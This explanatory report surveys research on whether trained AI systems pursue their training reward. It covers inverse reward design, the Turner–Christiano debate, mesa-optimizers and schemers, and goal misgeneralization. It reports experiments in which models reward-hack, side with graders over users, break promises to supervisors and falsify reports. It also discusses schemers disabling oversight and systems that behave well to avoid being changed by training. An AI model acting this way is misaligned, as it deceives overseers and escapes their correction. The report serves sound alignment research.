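In tests on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, robots that used the method reliably avoided lava when they had a feature that identified it. They also avoided a form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but on the new maps some squares registered as the target on only one of them. A robot that took its reward literally could end up on those squares, while one that used the method went to the target that both sensors indicated.

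In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still helped, but it did worse when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target before the robot started reasoning about rewards.

Papers such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still use the idea of a hidden true reward behind an imperfect stated one. But inverse reward design has serious limits. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should ask the designer in such cases. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward Alice might have written.

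The true reward must also be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this by allowing any set of candidate rewards whose probabilities one can approximately update, but someone still has to supply the set.

The hardest assumption to accept may be that the designer can make random mistakes but not systematic ones, and that the measure works well in the situations the designer had in mind. The health systems that used cost in place of need had the right patients in mind, but their measure was wrong for those patients. A system that reasoned like Alice's robot would have treated the choice of cost as good evidence of what the health systems wanted.

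## Whether the measure a system was trained on is its goal

Alice's robot contains its reward. The weights for steps and grass squares are part of its program, and it uses them to compare routes before it moves. The melanoma network contains nothing like that. The log loss belongs to the training code, and once training is over the engineers can delete that code without changing a single label the network gives. Yet people commonly describe both systems as having the goal of doing well on their measure. The reasoning usually runs as follows:

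1. Training selects systems that score high on a measure $R$.
2. A system selected for scoring high on $R$ aims at $R$.
3. So the trained system aims at $R$.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion will expect the system to keep pursuing $R$ in situations that never came up in training, for example by tampering with its score if it gets the chance.

### Goal as a convention

In reinforcement learning, step 2 is close to a definition, because textbooks introduce the reward as what an agent is meant to maximize. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies the same usage to all of machine learning, defining a goal as what the objective function encodes and an intention as the human act of choosing and endorsing that function. On this usage, the melanoma network's goal is a low log loss, and we can know this without looking inside the network.

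This usage suits Hilbert's purpose of tracing responsibility back to people. Hilbert compares even "unsupervised" learning to an employee under management by objectives, who is still following orders. But an employee with a sales target may want the bonus, a promotion or a quiet life, and you can't tell which from the written target. Defining a system's goal as $R$ is a convention, so it doesn't support the claim that the system will pursue $R$ everywhere.

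Systems that choose their own objectives complicate the convention. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that picks a state $g$ as its goal, gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, and later picks another. It chooses by expected prediction error:

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the discounted reward the agent would actually collect from state $s$, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its own estimate. Suppose the end of a maze is three steps away, the discount is 0.9 and the game stops there. The true value is $0.9^3$, or 0.73. If the agent's estimate is 0.20, the difference is 0.53 and the maze is an attractive goal. Once the agent knows the maze, the difference is zero and it turns to something else. A human wrote the formula for $U$, so Hilbert's usage still applies, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether the agent is currently heading for the end of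 the maze.

### What training selects

"Selects" suggests a choice among many finished systems. Training by small steps works differently. In a basic policy-gradient method, the program takes action $a$, receives reward $R$, and the algorithm changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,R\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more probable, and the reward $R$ scales the step. A reward of 1 therefore makes the program somewhat more likely to repeat that action in the same state, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

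An action that the program never tries has no effect on the weights, however high its reward. Suppose the booking program has a 1 in 10,000 chance per patient of overwriting its own score file, which would earn it a very high reward. After 1,000 patients there is a 90% chance that this has never happened, and in that case the weights are exactly what they would be if the file were locked.

Turner (2022) makes a similar point in *Reward is not the optimization target* about the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy. They cover algorithms such as value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes those values back to neighbouring states. If a drug had a huge reward, its value would spread back through the table until a person following the policy would cross the world to take it. People don't behave this way because they don't explore everything, and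 a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Step 1 therefore holds only in a modest form. Later versions of a system tend to score higher than earlier ones in situations like those in training.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner mainly disputes step 2. In the update rule above, $R$ sets how far the weights move, but the network never receives it as an input. The update reinforces whatever led to the action, whether or not that had anything to do with reward.

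In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The network was presumably processing trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its weights. Nothing in its training has given it a concern with the button, so it has no obvious reason to seize it. It may even have a reason to stay away, since pressing the button could turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, then withdrew this as a general rule. The revised essay describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.)

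During training, the robot gets a reward exactly when trash goes into the can, so selecting for reward also selects for binning trash. If the can is the only red object in the room, it also selects for putting things into red objects. A robot that cares about reward would score no higher than a robot with either of the other two goals, so training wouldn't favour it. Turner also points to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue genetic fitness above all else. A single counterexample is enough to show that step 2 isn't valid as a general rule, although it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

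Turner allows that a system could aim at reward. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A system that already thinks about reward when the reward arrives could become one, because training would strengthen those thoughts too. But Turner predicts that reward will be at most a secondary concern.

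### Replies to Turner

Part of the disagreement is about words. A learning algorithm pushes weights towards higher reward, but this does not settle what the resulting policy pursues. Similarly, a biologist can say that natural selection favours fitness without claiming that foxes want to be fit. Many researchers who say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward may be describing only the algorithm. If so, they can accept Turner's thesis and deny that they ever needed correcting.

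Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed more substantially in a comment on Turner's essay. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will perform better by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, and that training will favour the first approach over time.

A simplified calculation shows why a small advantage in reward could be enough. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a way of choosing by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its average reward. Suppose also that trying to complete the task earns an average of 0.90, while working out what will earn the most reward earns 0.92. If the two start at even odds, the second is favored by about 7 to 1 after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000 to 1 after 5,000.

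Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought such a steady advantage plausible where people rate the answers, because a system can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. There would be no steady advantage for training to act on if reward and task differed only when a system seized control of its own reward. Steve Byrnes objected that other factors may also matter. For instance, regularization, which penalizes some settings of the weights, can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. He also argued that a system that comes to care about the task early, and understands its situation, may avoid the experiences that would change it. Christiano replied that this works only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

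The calculation began with even odds, but if the reward-directed way of choosing starts with zero probability, it still has zero after 5,000 rounds. Starting at zero is a fair assumption for a checkers program with random weights, which has no concept of reward, but a poor one for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Turner's essay notes that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet analyzed, so his argument is weakest for language models, which are now the most important of these systems.

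Reinforcement learning systems that plan raise a different problem. Some learn a model of the world that predicts future reward, then search for actions with a high predicted total. Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change its weights could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it. He was willing to bet on this for EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model. Turner answered that people often avoid a vice because they expect it to change them. But in 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which have no such model. The essay therefore does not cover Alice's robot, which works by comparing the reward of different routes.

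One could also reply that the argument covers only single training runs and leaves out the developers, who change the algorithm, the data or the network and try again until the system scores well. This partly restores step 1, because developers can find high-scoring systems that one run would miss. It does little for step 2, because developers who judge by the score can't tell a system whose goal is a high score from one with a different goal that happens to produce a high score.

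### Base and learned objectives

Evan Hubinger and co-authors distinguish two kinds of objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the quantity it improves the base objective, which this report calls the training objective. A trained system may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do best by some standard. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because the base optimizer adjusts the system based only on its behaviour.

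A system has a mesa-objective only if it carries out such a search. The melanoma network may just turn patterns of colour and shape into a probability, in which case it has a base objective but no objective of its own. Step 3 would then be false of it for that reason, rather than because of a mismatch of goals.

Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, saw little new in Turner's thesis. Their paper describes a system that understands its training and behaves well so that training won't change it. He argued that this scenario makes sense only if training reinforces whatever produces good behaviour. Turner replied that the paper still calls reward functions "objectives" and focuses on what training selects rather than how it changes a network. Van Merwijk considered that a matter of terminology. Van Merwijk seems right about the scenario, since it requires a system to earn a high reward while wanting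 something else.

### Motives that fit the same scores

If scores can't distinguish between motives, they may at least narrow them down. A method called the behavioral selection model starts from patterns of computation inside a system that drive its actions. It then considers which patterns would, through the actions they cause in training, bring about their own survival into deployment (the system's use after training). *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds:

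- Fitness-seekers want to survive training, or want something close to a cause of that, such as reward.
- Schemers want power in the long run, and survive training as a means to it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together score well, such as flattering the user and writing code that recognizes a particular test.

In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training, including by reward hacking whenever that increases their reward. In use, they can behave very differently. A schemer may disable oversight when it gets the chance, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a novel strategy.

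"Aiming at reward" also covers several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a system that aims for a high reward for the whole episode (a group of actions that share a reward) from one that aims only for a high return on its current action (the discounted total of the rewards from that action onwards). The two behave alike if developers give one reward at the end of each episode, as is standard for language models, but their behavior can differ when developers score individual actions differently. A third system aims to influence what the model does in deployment, and would give up reward to do so.

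Redwood Research offers a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to work out, at least implicitly, that scoring well serves its long-term aim. If scoring well is always the right choice in training, that extra reasoning is unnecessary there and may disappear. This is a simplicity argument, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is in real networks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system might revise its motives by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection.

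### Testing whether models seek reward

Turner's definition suggests testing a system by separating reward from what normally goes with it and seeing which one the system follows. This is hard to do in a prompt. When researchers told GPT-5.5 that the grader wanted one style of code and the user wanted another, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style the user wanted.

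Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed by training them further. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated invented facts as established. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to code that builds lists in a single expression, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, so that the model couldn't simply imitate other AI systems. For a feature $f$ of the code, a grader $G$ and another party $D$, the measure is

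$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\text{not }f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\text{not }f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second party is necessary because models draw inferences about what people would endorse. In an earlier version with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its code to suit an invented EU law because it had concluded that the leadership would endorse the law.

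The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above the user for the model trained to please the user, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

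Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise far less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. These results are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can control a model's behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen that control. They are weaker evidence about the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents also described situations much like the promise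 test, which may have enlarged the effect.

The promise test doesn't quite match Turner's definition either, because breaking the promise brought both the reward and a finished task. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, the method also doesn't distinguish a simple reward-seeker, which values a grader's approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which uses approval to protect some other aim.

Reward hacking alone is even weaker evidence that a model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave perfectly if it believes that good behaviour scores well. Reward hacking and reward-seeking do tend to occur together. The average gap on list-building was 86 percentage points for a version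 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 points to 15 in a reward-hacking version.

Some observers doubt that "goal" is the right word. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus doesn't act as it would if it were trying to satisfy a user, or even to fool a judge, and compares its behaviour to "obeying an overpowering urge". One of the researchers behind the belief experiments cited their results in reply. Those results are evidence against a fixed urge to write code one way, since the code changed with the model's beliefs. But they come from other models, and they don't show whether Opus plans for a grader's approval or has habits triggered by beliefs about graders.

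### A thermostat, a chess program and a prompted model

A thermostat has never been through training, so the selection argument doesn't apply to it. It turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 degrees and off when the reading is higher. By convention its goal is a reading of 20, because somebody set the dial to 20. The owner wants a warm room, but a lamp beside the sensor can keep the heating off while the room gets cold. We can also call the reading the thermostat's own goal, since it corrects for an open window by running the heating longer. This shorthand is harmless, but it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a description of the switch.

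A chess program that searches for wins has a goal in a stronger sense. Its code contains a rule for recognizing a won position, and it searches possible moves for a way to reach one. The goal is a component that an engineer can find and replace. If the new rule makes the player who loses every piece the winner, the same search will start giving pieces away. Many such programs also rely on learned estimates of positions, as Mitchell's checkers program does, and a wrong estimate can lead the search into a lost position. The search covers only legal moves, so the program aims at winning on the board and cannot aim at a "1" in the results file. The language models that Maier and colleagues describe, which exploited flaws in a chess environment, could aim at either.

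Suppose a parent asks a language model to play chess against a child and lose narrowly, without letting the child notice. The model was never scored on this in training. By convention, its goal is to produce text that scores highly on its training objective, but that doesn't help the parent predict its next move. The parent can predict better by assuming the model's goal is to lose narrowly, in which case it should answer a blunder by the child with a worse one. A plausible explanation is that training strengthened a general tendency to follow instructions, and the prompt supplies the particular aim, much as the engineer supplied a new rule to the chess program.

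A prompt controls a language model less firmly than a rule controls a search. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 snapshot for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also found that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on. In a table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model reward-hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had likely intended. If each prompt had about 20 runs, as the round numbers suggest, the rise to 95% amounts to three runs and may be chance, but the instruction clearly failed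 to set the model's aim either way.

Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain range of inputs. The same model might try to please the user in ordinary conversation and the grader in programming tasks that resemble its training, so the parent and a software company could disagree about its goal and both be right.

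## Systems that score well in training and pursue something else

Suppose an agent in a video game gets a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin sits at the right-hand end of every training level. An agent that looks for the coin and an agent that runs to the end earn the same reward. Testing an agent on one level with the coin in the middle can show which goal it has, which more levels like the training ones can't do.

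*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

The ambiguity can be harder to notice than a coin that never moves. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. The user dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. Her true weights are −5 per stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 per unit of price. The assistant settles on −5, +2 and +1, as if she enjoyed flying at night and paying more. One of her past choices was between these three flights:

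| Flight | Value under her weights | Value under the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the non-stop flight first, so the assistant predicts her choice correctly. Suppose there are two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 8. She would take the day flight, but the assistant books the night flight. The number of stops had always decided her past choices, so they contained little information about her other preferences.

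Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is a poor proxy for the intended one. The agent that runs past the coin is a case of misgeneralization, because the designers want it to get the coin and reward it only for doing so.

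### The first experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents. The researchers adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a few. The agents saw only pixels and trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one thing about the levels.

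| Game | Rewarded for | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere within reach | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | Reaching a piece of cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | Line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
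| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the second maze, training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so going to the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. Keys and Chests is more surprising because the agent never got a reward for picking up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so gathering as many as possible was a good way to open chests. In testing, the agent kept gathering keys it had no use for, and occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

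Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the first experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right, up-right or down-right, which often got the coin because it lay on the way. The trained agent's small lead may come from dodging monsters and lava. In one level it reached the far wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Shah and colleagues found in their own replication that an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. However, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than an agent that could not detect it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

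Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. The agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher shares helped further. This is striking because an agent loses very little reward by ignoring coins in such a mixture. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, ignoring them in 2% of levels reduces its reward by about 0.8%.

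Variation doesn't always work so fast. In the first maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

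### A definition in three conditions

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, with or without rewards. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs in a new setting if three conditions hold:

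- The system is capable of the intended goal there.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each episode, and it gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

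The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It had also never received a reward for following anyone. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is also a failure, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because an agent stuck in one place isn't doing any other task well.

The first condition is the hardest to check because it concerns what a system would do after tuning. Langosco and colleagues don't require it and define the failure only as an agent acting in a goal-directed way while earning little reward. Shah and colleagues added the condition to exclude agents that can't pursue the intended goal at all, and they describe their definition of capability as provisional.

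A system can also create the new situation itself. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had encountered periods without monsters and didn't do this.

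The melanoma program could fail in a similar way. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Narla and colleagues, whose skin-lesion algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. If doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, a network that relies on rulers will do well on the 4,000 held-back photographs, because they came from the same doctors. The hospitals could run the equivalent of the moved-coin test by cropping the rulers from some photographs and checking whether the program's labels change.

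Shah and colleagues interpret Narla's algorithm as having the goal of detecting rulers. This stretches their third condition, because an algorithm that is more likely to label an image "malignant" when it contains a ruler may still be a poor detector of rulers. Langosco and colleagues think that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in programs that only classify. The distinction hardly matters for the hospitals, because patients whose melanomas are photographed without a ruler are at risk either way. It matters more for systems that act, since a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down, and the agent with the anti-expert did.

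### Which goal training produces

Ambiguity alone doesn't determine which of the possible goals a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features, or goals on which the agents can make progress more often. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it would learn.

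The researchers trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape. Twelve agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 had a second stage of training, with either a different object or the same one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

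The agents could have behaved erratically here, as nothing in training rewarded a consistent ranking. To test for one, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs, whereas guessing would get about half.

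Goals from the first stage also survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level while changing the colour and shape values as little as possible. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at zero, and colours and shapes are equally easy to learn.

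| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage a black cross is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". The agent has learned less about black than it would have without the first stage, and it still values red. It now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4. Given one of each, it would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black ones.

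In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and learning one can affect the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to a larger set of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests.

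These findings all come from one kind of network in simple mazes, with a single training run per agent. Rules of thumb are risky even in this setting. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, but the agent in Langosco and colleagues' second maze chose by colour 89% of the time.

### The same training data under different descriptions

Language models can misgeneralize from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, ten dialogues about sums such as $j + o - 6$. In each, the computer asked for the values of the two unknowns and then gave the answer. When the researchers asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it often asked for the value of 6 first. The ten dialogues fit both the rule "ask about whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

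Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can have effects well beyond those examples. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. It fits less closely than other cases, because a general tendency towards malice isn't a task that a model can do well or badly. But as in goal misgeneralization, the training examples are ambiguous, since both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a general wish to do harm would produce them.

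If so, removing the ambiguity should change what the model learns, even if the examples stay the same. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding an instruction to the training examples and leaving it out after training. In a simple case, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

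In another case, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them without an instruction later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half came with the instruction during training, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This fits how log loss works. A model instructed to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so the choice of language adds little to the loss and causes only a small change to the weights.

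Putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and answers expressing odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that described writing code but didn't mention flaws had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

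A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), studied four cases in which training data taught something useful along with something unwanted. One closely resembles CoinRun. A model had to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and in the training data every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, while all others had 2 or less. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on the word would do badly. Ordinary training lowered accuracy. Most of the loss was recovered when the researchers explicitly instructed the model to rate such reviews higher during training and left the instruction out at test.

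They trained another model only on programming solutions that passed the visible test without solving the problem, and tried four instructions that openly asked for such solutions. With two of these instructions, the model later wrote correct solutions more often than it had before any fine-tuning, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

The method is sensitive to wording. In a mathematics task where the user was always right in training, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. How strongly an instruction did this correlated with its later success in four settings, with coefficients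 between 0.57 and 0.90, but the rule failed for a model that didn't already follow instructions. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

The unwanted behaviour does not disappear, either. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in models trained with the protective instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour more strongly if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That study covers two behaviours in small models and shows only a correlation. Still, a model that behaves well under ordinary prompts may behave badly under others.

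### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An agent that runs past a coin could be pursuing the right-hand end of the level, the wall at that end, or something else nobody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues tested the first two against each other by making the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should stop there or come back to it. Their agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

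The same agent had a second network, called the critic, which estimated during training how much reward lay ahead. The algorithm used these estimates to adjust the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates favoured the wall, and the policy moved right. If "the agent's goal" means whatever best predicts its actions, the policy determines that goal.

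Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a path $\tau$ shows any goal at all. It compares two explanations:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that reacts to its input, averaged over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. If the first probability is higher, the path counts as goal-directed.

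On a small grid, the test classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed and a mostly random path as produced by a device. But the researchers had scripted these paths to represent the different kinds of failure, so the result shows only that the test sorts clear cases correctly. The sums quickly become impossible to compute as the environment grows.

The CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, rather than anything that should be called a goal. Armstrong and colleagues' simple program supports this view, since it collected nearly as many coins without having learned anything. The agent's behaviour in the first maze is harder to explain as a habit, because reaching the upper right corner of a maze it has never seen requires different moves each time, sometimes away from the corner.

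The two experiments show that training on a correct reward can produce competent behaviour that fits another goal. Neither shows that the agent represents the corner or the right-hand end internally, or searches for a way to get there. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate such a search, and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require one. The experiments also provide little evidence of how common this behaviour is, because researchers designed most of the examples to produce it.

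Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behaviour can ever settle what goal a system is pursuing. They discuss a measure by which a mouse in a maze is directed at cheese to the extent that its moves can be predicted by assuming it is trying to get the cheese. If the maze has no cheese, every move is equally good for getting it, so wandering at random is optimal. The measure's proponents give such cases a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score possible in those cases.

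A deeper problem is deciding how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and its moves could be the same in each case. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of it.

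Observers do supply the list of possible goals. Moving the coin rules out "reach the coin", but it leaves all the goals that nobody has listed. Some listed goals still predict behavior better than others. "Move right" and "reach the wall" led to different predictions about the permeable wall, and only one came true. A description that predicts well may be enough for engineers who want to know what a system will do next, provided they remember that they have tested it only in certain situations.

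### Looking inside the system

Researchers can also look for the goal inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the network from its internal numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks may pursue the same goal through entirely different internal workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that only looks for something yellow will find the cheese in a maze where nothing else is yellow, even though nothing inside the mouse represents cheese.

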